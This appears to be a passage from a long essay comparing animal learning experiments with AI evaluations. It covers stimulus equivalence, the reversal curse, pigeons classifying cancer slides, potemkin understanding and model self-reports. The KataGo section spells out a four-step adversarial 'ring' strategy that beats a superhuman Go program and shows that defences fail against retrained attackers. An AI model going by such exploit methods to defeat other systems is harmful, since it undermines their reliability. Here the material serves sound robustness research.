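Sidman's team spent more than 15 hours over four weeks teaching him to match 20 three-letter printed words with the spoken ones. He reached 100% on one version of the exercise, then did badly on the next, which used the same words but put the right answers in different places among different distractors. He had apparently learned the positions and the particular wrong answers. The team kept adding new versions, and his first scores on them gradually rose. At the end he got 80% on the version from the original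 test, which he had never practised.

The team then repeated the tests he had failed. He could now match the printed words with the pictures in both directions and read the words aloud, although nobody had taught him to do either. He had learned 40 relations between spoken words and pictures or print, and these had given him nearly 40 new ones between pictures and print.

The journal *Science* rejected the report. Its reviewer wanted a comparison with words that the youth had not learned to match with sounds, to check that he wasn't just getting better at this type of exercise. Sidman replied that the youth had only one try at each item, which left no time for gradual learning. That is a good answer, because practice with the windows could not have taught him which of eight printed words goes with a picture of a hen. The comparison would still have helped rule out the possibility that he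 had learned some of the words elsewhere during the month.

Sidman also admits that they were lucky. Some later learners needed several tests before the new relations appeared, and if one of those learners had come first, Sidman would probably have concluded that the method didn't work.

The new training consisted only of choosing among given answers, so this is good evidence that such training can produce more than the trained choices. But the same team had already spent years teaching the youth to dress, draw and name things, and he could say the words aloud before the new training began.

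### Monkeys, pigeons and a sea lion

Also in 1982, Sidman and other colleagues gave symmetry tests to monkeys, baboons and preschool children. Most of the children passed after very little training, while every monkey and baboon performed at chance. In such experiments, researchers usually mix unrewarded test trials with familiar ones. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* explains that this prevents the animals from learning the reversed relation during the test.

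The animals may have failed partly because of where the items appeared. In a later experiment, Iver Iversen and colleagues trained monkeys to match identical items, with the sample always on the middle key. When they moved the sample to a side key, the monkeys' accuracy fell to chance. The monkeys had learned something more like "when red is in the middle, press red at the side" than "match red with red". A symmetry test usually moves the items too, so an animal may fail because it has never seen them in those positions. Pigeons still showed no symmetry in several experiments that controlled for position.

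A sea lion did much better. In 1993 Ronald Schusterman and David Kastak reported training it on 30 classes of three images, A, B and C. It learned A → B in all 30 classes, and then they tested B → A in 12 of them, six at a time. To pass a test, it had to get the first trial right and make at most one error overall. It passed three of the first six tests, no better than chance, and the researchers taught it the reversals it had failed. It then passed five of the second six. After it had learned B → C, it passed 10 of 12 tests of C → B and most of the tests of transitivity. It seems to have learned from the examples that relations in this task worked in both directions.

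Some pigeons have also passed with the right training. In 2005 Andrea Frank and Edward Wasserman showed pigeons two pictures in succession in the same place and measured how fast they pecked at the second. Two birds were trained on a mix of ordinary pairs and identical pairs, in which a picture followed itself. When the ordinary pairs were reversed, these birds pecked more if the pictures belonged together, while two birds trained without the identical pairs did not. Another two birds also failed at first, but one passed after the researchers added the identical pairs. In another team's similar procedure with colours and lines, four of seven birds passed.

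By the end of 2007, researchers had published 24 such studies with 229 animals, about 41% of which showed some sign of symmetry. This figure may be too high, because it counts every animal in a group as passing if the group passed on average. Some of the passes also have simpler explanations. With two options, an animal can choose correctly by avoiding the wrong one. In one experiment with rats, the wrong option in the reversed task was an item the rats could have learned to avoid in training, so they could have succeeded without reversing the trained relation.

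Pigeons can also learn general relations when the training is varied enough. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes birds that learned to judge whether two photographs were the same and could then judge new photographs. In related work, pigeons could do this only after training with about 256 pictures.

*Symbolic Representation by Pigeons* argues that when pigeons learn to treat two different stimuli alike, the stimuli come to have the same meaning for them. "Meaning" seems a strong word for a shared response to two stimuli, but the finding suggests that training on choices can connect items in ways the trainer never rewarded directly.

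### Whether equivalence needs language

Some psychologists think people pass these tests because they have language. According to Pauline Horne and Fergus Lowe, a child who calls both the picture and the printed word "cat" can use the name to match them, so a creature without names should fail. Sidman instead thought equivalence came from the ordinary effects of reward and might be part of what makes language possible.

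There is evidence that names help. *Naming, the formation of stimulus classes, and applied behavior analysis* (1996) cites a study in which children with autism could form equivalence classes after learning to give the items in each class the same spoken name. Sidman accepted that naming might have helped the youth connect the words with the pictures. But the sea lion's results are strong evidence that names aren't necessary. In 2001, it and a second sea lion passed further tests.

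Training with symbols is not always enough to produce symmetry either. In *Testing for symmetry in the conditional discriminations of language-trained chimpanzees*, Dugdale and Lowe (2000) gave symmetry tests to Sherman and Lana, two chimpanzees with long training in matching symbols to objects and objects to symbols. Both failed, even when correct answers on the test trials earned a reward. The result is weaker than it looks, because the test used unfamiliar colours and shapes, and the chimpanzees also began to fail on the relations they had just learned, so something other than a lack of symmetry was going wrong.

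### Lana's sentences

The chimpanzees Lana, Sherman and Austin learned to use lexigrams, geometric figures on coloured backgrounds that each stood for a word. Lana pressed keys in sequences such as "please machine give apple", and a machine delivered what she asked for. Some people saw these sequences as the beginnings of grammar.

Claudia Thompson and Russell Church offered a simpler account in *An Explanation of the Language of a Chimpanzee* (1980). They argued that two ordinary kinds of learning could produce most of Lana's sentences. In their account, she learned which lexigram went with each thing she might want (paired-associate learning), and she learned to choose among six stock sentences depending on the situation. If the food was already in the machine, she used a sentence asking the machine to give it to her, and if the machine was empty, she used one asking for it to be filled.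 She then put the right lexigram in the sentence's gap. A system could do this without knowing what "give" means. James Pate and Duane Rumbaugh replied in 1983 that these two processes were not enough to explain everything Lana did.

A chimpanzee that did understand the lexigrams might have produced many of the same sentences, though. Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and colleagues (1980), in *Reference*, tested chimpanzees on a task they had not practised. They taught Lana, Sherman and Austin to label three foods as "food" and three tools as "tool". Later they showed the chimpanzees only the lexigrams for other foods and tools and asked for the same labels. The lexigram for a banana looks nothing like food, so to label it correctly a chimpanzee has to use some connection between the lexigram and bananas.

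Sherman and Austin labelled many items correctly in blind tests that counted only their first attempt at each, but Lana failed. Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues concluded that an ape can use symbols much as people do without understanding that the symbols represent things.

Epstein (1982) argued in *"Representation" in the Chimpanzee* that even Sherman and Austin might not have understood what they were doing. Over months of training, food lexigrams had appeared with food more often than tool lexigrams had, so the food lexigrams may have made the chimpanzees salivate. The animals could then have chosen "food" if their mouths watered and "tool" if they didn't. This would also explain why they sometimes chose "food" for a tool they had often seen with food, such as a knife or a cutting board.

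The explanation fits those mistakes well, but nobody had measured the salivation. It also has trouble explaining why Lana failed, since her lexigrams had come with food too. A fairer test would use two categories that the chimpanzees had met equally often with food. Epstein acknowledges that chimpanzees might pass it, but says this wouldn't be evidence of representation and would only require a more complicated account of their training and biology. That goes too far, because then no success could count in the chimpanzees' favour.

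### The conversation between Jack and Jill

Epstein had already worked on a similar question with pigeons. In a 1978 experiment, Sherman and Austin had used lexigrams to tell each other which food an experimenter had hidden. Epstein, Lanza and Skinner (1980), in *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)*, trained two pigeons called Jack and Jill to do something comparable with colours. A clear partition separated the birds, and each had its own set of keys. A typical exchange went like this:

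1. Jack pecked a key marked WHAT COLOR?.
2. Jill put her head through a curtain, saw a red, green or yellow light that Jack couldn't see, and pecked the key marked R, G or Y.
3. Jack pecked a key marked THANK YOU, which gave Jill some grain.
4. Jack looked at the letter that Jill had lit up and pecked the key of that colour, which gave him some grain too.

After five weeks of separate training, the birds completed more than 50% of the trials correctly the first time they worked together. Chance was about 11% (1/3 × 1/3), because each bird had to choose correctly among three options. After five days of living together, they were over 90% correct. The researchers then covered Jill's letters for 135 trials, and Jack's accuracy fell to 30%, close to the 33% he would get by guessing. This shows that Jack was relying on the letters rather than on some movement or sound Jill made.

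The report calls the exchange a "sustained and natural conversation", then explains each step by its rewards. Jack asked for the colour, for example, because pecking that key had regularly led to a lit letter, which had led to grain. Epstein and colleagues suggest that similar accounts would work for the chimpanzees and for comparable human language. Savage-Rumbaugh (1984), in *Verbal behavior at a procedural level in the chimpanzee*, observes that Epstein and colleagues used words like "conversation" with tongue in cheek. She responds by describing one of the ape projects in behaviourist terms too, so that readers can compare the two accounts.

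The pigeons show that an exchange can look like a conversation when each bird has learned only its own part, but this doesn't show that Sherman and Austin had learned only theirs. The chimpanzees also sorted lexigrams that nobody had taught them to sort. Swapping the pigeons' roles would have been a comparable test. Jill had learned to go from colours to letters and Jack from letters to colours. If the letters stood for colours, each bird should have been able to do the other's matching at once. Epstein (1981), in *Animal Communication*, reports that they later learned each other's roles, but a bird that needs to learn the reversed task has not passed a symmetry test.

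Two pigeons later appeared to lie. In *"Lying" in the Pigeon*, Lanza, Starr and Skinner (1982) rewarded reports of red more than reports of yellow or green, and both birds went through a period of reporting other colours as red. A person who lies usually means to make someone believe something false, whereas the pigeons may just have pecked the key that was rewarded most.

### "A is B" and "B is A"

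In 2023 language models failed a test much like the one for symmetry. Lukas Berglund and colleagues, in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, for example that the director of a certain film is Daphne Barrington. When the description had come before the name in training, the model named the person correctly from the description 96.7% of the time, but gave the correct description from the name only about 0.1% of the time.

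"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar result with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named correctly, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time.

These models had learned from text rather than by choosing among given answers, but they showed the same pattern as many of the animals. Their failure is more serious in one respect, because the reversed statement does follow from the original. However, the models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, but didn't do so with facts they had stored in training. This is probably because training to predict the next word makes later words more probable given the earlier ones, but does little to make earlier words more probable given the later ones.

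Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the problem. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on text in both directions. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw conclusions from its training statements, then added those conclusions to the training material. Both methods improved performance on reversed questions. LLaDA, a 2025 model that learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, recalled the previous line of a Chinese poem almost as well as the next one. Including both directions in the training helped, as it had with the sea lion.

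Boshi Wang and Huan Sun suggested a deeper cause in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025). They argue that a model may represent the same person differently when it reads the name than when it has to predict it. This resembles the monkeys' trouble with red in the middle and red at the side. They also built a network with a different design that could learn to reverse relations without reversed training text.

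*Testing Stimulus Equivalence in Transformer-Based Agents* (2024) is a closer counterpart to the animal experiments. Alexis Carrillo and Moisés Betancort trained networks of the same general types as GPT and BERT, an earlier language model, on matching-to-sample. The networks mastered the trained relations in all 12 simulations, but they passed the tests of untrained relations only when the training linked the items in a chain and taught them which options to reject. Carrillo and Betancort suspect that even then the networks were using rules about what to reject, much as the rats may have done.

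## Testing in situations unlike the training

An equivalence test changes the relation a learner has to use but keeps the items from its training. Most transfer tests change the items or the whole situation, and they are easy to design badly. A shortcut will still work if the new problems are too similar to the old ones, and a system that understands its task may fail if they need extra knowledge. The tester has to keep the required knowledge the same and change everything a shortcut could rely on.

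It helps to write down before the test what each explanation of the system's success predicts. Suppose a pigeon has learned to sort photographs of benign and malignant tissue. It may remember each picture, go by colour because malignant slides tend to be darker, or respond to the tissue's structure.

| What the bird relies on | Old slides | New slides | New slides with colour and brightness evened out |
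|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of each picture | High | Chance | Chance |
| Colour or darkness | High | High | Chance |
| Structure of the tissue | High | High | High |

The old slides can't separate the three explanations, however many trials the bird completes. Writing down the predictions before the test stops the tester from reinterpreting the result afterwards.

Some tests use pairs of problems that look almost the same but have different answers. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) uses such pairs from the board game Go. A liberty is an empty point next to a group of stones. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and a move that leaves a group with one liberty is an atari. In one pair of positions, shifting a single black stone gives the white group an extra liberty, so the same move is no longer an atari. A system that relies on the general look of the board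 will tend to give the same answer to both.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, turned this idea into a score for language models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and changed either the wording alone or the meaning as well. The score is

(share of answers that change with the meaning) − (share that change with the wording alone)

If 90% of answers change in the first case and 15% in the second, the score is 0.75. A model that ignores every change scores 0, and so does one that changes its answer whenever anything changes. Most of the models Han and colleagues tested scored above zero. They also point out that a model can be sensitive to wording and still use meaning, so a drop in accuracy after rewording doesn't settle whether it uses meaning.

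### Pigeons and cancer images

Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, carried out much of the pigeon test with real birds. Four pigeons saw full-colour slides of breast tissue on a touchscreen. After pecking at the picture, a bird chose between a blue and a yellow button, and a right choice earned a food pellet. After a wrong choice, the same slide came back until the bird got it right. The birds did 144 trials a day on 24 slides, and their accuracy rose from 50% to 85% in 15 days. They then practised for five days on rotated and mirrored copies of the slides.

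For the test, the researchers mixed 24 new slides in with the familiar ones. Either button earned food on the new slides, so the birds couldn't learn the answers during the test. On the first day they got 87% of the familiar slides right and 85% of the new ones, a result that memory of individual pictures can't explain.

The role of colour is less clear. Four other birds trained from the start on slides in a single purple hue, with brightness and contrast evened out as far as possible. They also reached about 85% on their training slides, but only about 70% on new ones. Tissue structure is therefore enough for a pigeon to do clearly better than chance. But because these birds trained without colour differences, their result doesn't show which cues the first four used. A direct test would be to take birds that had trained with colour and show them new slides without it.

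The researchers also pooled the votes of the second group, once those birds had trained on all 48 slides. Each slide's score was the number of birds, from zero to four, that called it malignant. They then calculated the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random malignant slide scores higher than a random benign one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The individual birds got between 0.73 and 0.85, and the flock got 0.99. This figure isn't the percentage of slides the flock classified correctly, although Levenson and colleagues also describe it as 99% accuracy. It also can't show how well a flock would do with new patients, because the birds had already received food for the right answers on these slides.

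Two other groups of pigeons were trained on mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. One group learned to detect tiny specks of calcium, and the other learned to tell malignant masses from benign ones. The table gives average accuracy over the last four of the five test days.

| Task | Days of training | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides in colour | 20 | 85% | 83% |
| Calcium specks | 40 | 84% | 72% |
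| Masses | 80 | 74% | 44% |

Two birds eventually got about 80% right on their training images of masses, not far below the other birds' scores on tissue. Neither did reliably better than chance on new masses, so they had apparently memorised the 20 training images. Radiologists had got about 80% right on these masses, so the task was hard but possible. The buttons and rewards were much the same in all three tasks, and only the tests on new images showed that the birds had learned something general in two of them and not in the third.

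All the birds that learned a task reached the lowest of the four levels, discriminating inputs. The birds that sorted tissue without colour arguably also reached the second, following the task, because they could apply what they had learned about tissue structure to new slides. But the slides they found hardest included a benign one with densely packed cells and a malignant one with few cells, which suggests that they relied on something like density or texture. Pathologists use such features too, but along with others. All the tissue slides were fairly clear cases from one medical centre, so birds using a shortcut that worked only on that centre's slides could still have passed the test. The experiment did not test whether the birds grasped what malignancy is or knew that they were judging it.

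### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Even a very strong system can fail in a situation that its training left out. KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits per move, and with a few thousand visits KataGo is far stronger than any human.

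For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could consult KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which a simple added rule prevented. Training the next version took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

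The attacker is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It wins against KataGo with one manoeuvre:

1. It places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It closes in until the ring can no longer escape capture, which usually decides the game.

KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the opponent captures its ring of stones. KataGo could have saved the ring much earlier.

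People can use the manoeuvre without a computer. A Go expert on the research team learned it from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy. The amateur would need to follow the four steps and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

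In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three kinds of defence against newly trained attackers. The figures for the December 2023 version come from *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the same research.

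| Defence | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% |
| A new program built on a different type of network | 78% |

The December 2023 version of KataGo did worse with less search, losing 65% of games at 4,096 visits. It also lost 91% of games at 512 visits to an attack without a ring, in which it needlessly let the attacker capture two stones. The defences worked well against the attacks used in training, and new attacks generally needed more computation to find. But none of the defences withstood an attacker trained specifically to beat it. Later versions of KataGo may do better.

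The attacker's 97% win rate measures the worst case, because the attacker searched for positions KataGo misjudges, so it doesn't show how often KataGo misjudges unfamiliar positions in general. The failure of the defences is more informative. Tseng and colleagues report that people find the variations on the ring about equally easy to defend against. KataGo needed training on ring positions to stop losing to one version, and then lost to the next. It judges most ordinary groups extremely well, but it seems not to have learned that a surrounded group without enough liberties is in danger whatever its shape. Its grasp of the subject matter is therefore partial, even though its ordinary play is better than any human's.

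### A model that could not finish a nearly finished puzzle

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model to solve the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid with one gap. The model had no pretraining on human language. It trained on a million solutions produced by a teacher program, learning to pick the next symbol from a menu of 17: the 15 tiles, the gap and a mark for "solved".

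The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards, nearly always with the teacher's exact moves. The puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards (16!/2) and training had covered only a million starting boards, so the model wasn't using a lookup table. When Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to output the final mark. It assigned its initial wrong moves probabilities of over 97%.

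Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training examples probably included none that started that close. For the same reason, a larger test on random boards would hardly ever have exposed the problem.

The model could, however, make the right last move in other games, since every puzzle it solved from a scrambled start passed through a board one move from the end. The difference here was that the game began with such a board, without the usual moves before it. Someone who understands the aim of the puzzle can finish from that board however it came about. The model's skill depended on the moves that came before, much as the monkeys' matching depended on the sample being on the middle key.

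### Defining a concept and misapplying it

It is harder to find situations that are new to a large language model, because its pretraining may have covered almost anything. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) instead compared different uses of the same concept. They start from the idea that a short exam can test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and write faulty haikus too.

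In their notation, an interpretation f of a concept gives each possible example or definition x the value 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions that no person could get entirely right while misunderstanding the concept. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of the story, if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

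An exam that reliably tests people's understanding of a concept is also valid for models if models can misunderstand the concept only in ways that people can.

The researchers used definitions as the keystones. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Guessing would get half of the judging tasks wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate on those tasks to make the rate for guessing 1.

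| Task | Potemkin rate, all models | Range across models | Tasks answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | 0.47–0.66 | About 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 0.23–0.62 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 0.29–0.52 | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme as required, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

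To check for inconsistency, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query which it was. The answers conflicted in about 11% of cases overall. In another test, a model that had answered a question correctly wrote new questions on the same topic, answered them, and graded its answers. It also graded answers it had deliberately made slightly wrong. About 31% of the time, it rejected an answer it had given as correct or accepted one it had deliberately made wrong. The researchers double this rate to 0.62 and call the result a lower bound, because the test does not detect cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it.

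When a model rejects its own answer, the conflict alone doesn't show whether the answer or the grading was wrong. Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and answered that they were third cousins. This was correct, because the two share great-great-grandparents, but Claude then rejected it, so the error was in the grading. That is still a failure to apply the concept, though it could be an occasional slip rather than a consistent misunderstanding.

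*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study had no human comparison group. It also questions the use of expert-labelled posts from a Reddit forum about overreacting as examples of psychological biases, and objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. The post halves the figures for all three tasks, but the table's note describes doubling only for judging examples, so 40% appears to be the real error rate for the other two. The missing comparison group is the most serious problem. Mancoridis and colleagues show examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would hardly make, but these can't establish how often people make other mistakes. The critic still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

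The newest models in the study, which were reasoning models, had mixed results. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself about its own examples in under 2% of cases, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. But on the self-grading test it had a doubled rate of 0.66, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46. These models are now well behind the best ones, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to current systems.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report* (2026) studied a related gap, between noticing a flaw and acting on it, by testing models on problems with a flaw that left nothing to solve. One of the weaker models noticed the flaw in eight replies but still gave numbers in five of them, such as the remaining bending moment in a structure that would already have collapsed. In two planned comparisons, the newer model rejected more of the impossible problems in all five designs.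 If neither model were really better, one of them would still lead in all five designs with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of problem.

### When the test is at fault

A system's failures can mislead us about what it knows as easily as its successes can. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. For example, English speakers know the grammar of their language but still stumble over a sentence with several nested clauses because their memory is limited.

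Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists show them an object that seems to float, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface, so they evidently expect it to fall. A test that removes such an obstacle can also confirm that knowledge is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers brought up a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

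Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. The second is especially relevant to systems that can only choose among given answers. An image classifier that labels a meaningless pattern "armadillo" may have had no option for "nothing". A person could say the pattern was nothing, but a fair comparison would make them choose from the same labels. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between performance and competence to language models.

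Sometimes the test questions are wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that specialists checked 56 challenges from a physics test called CritPt and found errors in 21 of them, but identified only five errors by GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the review, the model had scored about 32% on the full test, which would have looked like strong evidence that it didn't understand the physics.

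People also tend to judge machines by a standard that they don't apply to themselves. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this anthropofabulation, or comparing a nonhuman system with an inflated idea of human ability. Critics say that neural networks need too many examples, fail on strange inputs, can't be interpreted, and exploit rewards instead of solving problems. Buckner replies that people learn from more examples than they realize, that their decisions are also opaque, and that they exploit rewards too. Benny exploited a reward when he changed his answers to fit the key.

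This defence has limits. Buckner was writing about perception and strategy games, and deliberately left open whether what neural networks learn transfers to very different tasks. Human failings are also not evidence that a machine understands. If a pupil and a program both pass a chemistry exam by using clues in the answer options, neither has shown any knowledge of chemistry.

### A rule for fair comparison

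A failure should count against a system's understanding only as far as a system that did understand would probably have passed. As in the Bayes example, what matters is how likely the result is under each hypothesis. Before counting a failure, a tester should therefore check that:

- the question has a right answer that the available information supports;
- the system can handle the format, for instance by passing an equally demanding task that doesn't need the knowledge in question;
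- the failure persists when the system gets more time, clearer instructions or a suitable way to respond;
- people who understand the subject pass under comparable conditions, with their slips counted in the same way.

The pigeons' failure with masses meets these conditions fairly well. Biopsies had established the right answers, radiologists could find many of them, and other pigeons had used the same apparatus successfully. The failure is good evidence that these birds had learned nothing general about masses, but it doesn't show that pigeons are unable to.

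More search gives the Go program KataGo more time to choose a move. In eight of ten positions that it had misplayed at 1,600 visits, it chose a winning move with 500,000 visits, so limited search was partly responsible for those eight failures. But in five positions from games that it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

It is harder to test people fairly in this way, because nobody can freeze a champion's memory and play millions of games against them to find a blind spot. People might have blind spots that would look just as foolish. Researchers can still compare what happens after a blind spot is found. A beginner can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation, whereas KataGo kept losing to new versions of it after training on many examples.

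## Asking the system what it is doing

KataGo can't explain why it neglected its ring of stones, because it produces only moves and estimates of its chance of winning. A language model can answer questions about its own choices, so researchers can test more directly for the highest of the four levels, knowing what one is doing. But a fluent answer may have nothing to do with how the model chose. To check it, researchers need a way to find out what determined the choice without relying on the model's answers.

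### Reporting weights that nobody stated

The experiment closest to this question comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. "Macbeth" chose between condos, "Thor" between refrigerators, and so on. An agent's two options always differed on the same five attributes, which for the condos included floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The agent then preferred the option with the higher score:

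score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here the x's are the option's attributes on a common scale and the w's are the agent's weights. A negative weight on ceiling height would mean Macbeth likes low ceilings. Each model trained on 50 choices per agent, 5,000 in all, and the training data never included the weights.

This is option-selection training with two options. The models might not have learned the intended weights exactly, so the researchers had each model make 50 new choices per agent and worked backwards from those by logistic regression. For two condos a and b, this method assumes that

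P(model picks a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + β₅(a₅ − b₅)

It then finds the β's that make the model's actual picks most probable. These are the weights the model uses, regardless of its own description of them. If the model keeps picking the condo with the lower ceiling, the β for ceiling height is negative. With a β of −2 and everything else equal, the model would pick a condo whose ceiling was one unit higher only about 12% of the time.

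For the self-reports, the researchers asked each model to imagine making a choice for an agent and to state only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They asked ten times per agent and averaged the answers. Each request came in a fresh conversation, so the model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
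|---|---|---|
| Reports from the untuned model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row compares the untuned models' reports with the weights that the tuned models used, to test whether common sense about condos and refrigerators was enough to guess those weights. It wasn't, because the weights were random. Training on choices alone gave the tuned models information that they could report as numbers, although a correlation of 0.54 means that their reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

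For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights of 50 agents and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The reports now accounted for about 55% of the variation for agents whose weights the models had not been given.

Before the selection training, both models could already use language and had learned what a ceiling is, what it means to weigh one thing against another, and how to answer a question about preferences. The selection training added only the particular preferences. A system that had learned only to pick one of two condos might use the same weights but be unable to state them. The result therefore shows what selection training can add to a system that already has language, which is weaker than showing that such training produces self-knowledge.

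The questions also stated that the models were choosing a condo for Macbeth. Anscombe argued that one can know an action under some descriptions and not others, but her point hardly applies when the prompt supplies the description. The experiment tests knowledge of the grounds for a choice.

### How little it takes

A system can report accurately on what it is doing without introspecting. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspected, since training on the choices may also have separately taught the models to give reports that match them.

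Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that makes a model report its own behavior accurately. In one task, they trained a language model to prefer gambles to smaller but certain rewards. The training changed only one matrix in one layer, by adding to it the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, that means adjusting 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. They then asked the model questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety, and every answer in their test correctly described it as inclined to take risks. Adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity instead worked just as well.

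This suggests that a model may describe its choices correctly without using any information about them. A vector that pushes a model towards anything to do with risk will make it pick the gamble, and will also make it answer "risk" when offered the words "risk" and "safety". Bozoukov and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure computer code. Without any training in reporting on its behaviour, it correctly described its code as insecure in about 85% of its answers. The vectors for the two tasks were nearly unrelated, and a vector from one task produced accurate reports on the other only 10–22% of the time, so there was no sign of a general ability in the model to describe itself.

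A single push towards risk can't explain reports on 500 separate weights. But training might have linked Macbeth and high ceilings with something like dislike, and that link could produce both the choices and the reports. People may do something similar. To find out whether they like high ceilings, they probably picture a room and notice their reaction, without reviewing past decisions. That seems a good way to know their preferences, though it reveals little about how they decide.

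*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes four criteria for a report that shows real introspection. The table applies them to Plunkett and colleagues' models.

| Criterion | How the reports of weights do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: the report is true | Moderately well |
| Grounding: a different internal state would have led to a different report | Plausible, but a separate tendency to report could produce the same result |
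| Internality: the system doesn't infer the state from its own earlier outputs | Met, thanks to the fresh conversations |
| Metacognitive representation: the system registers the state as its own before reporting it | Not tested |

To test grounding, an experimenter has to change the internal state directly. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. The model was asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two models from 2025, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

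*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this ability to direct preference optimisation, a form of training that resembles option selection. The model receives pairs of replies, and the training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Before this stage, the open model OLMo couldn't tell whether anything had been injected. Afterwards, it claimed to notice something about 10 percentage points more often when there was something to notice than when there wasn't. In a rerun from the same starting point, training on pairs gave a margin of about 14 points, while training the model to imitate only the preferred replies gave a negative margin. So feedback that compares options can produce an ability that nobody trained for. But noticing that something odd has happened inside is much less than knowing why one chose an answer, and this model too had learned language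 before this training.

### A theory of AI assistants in general

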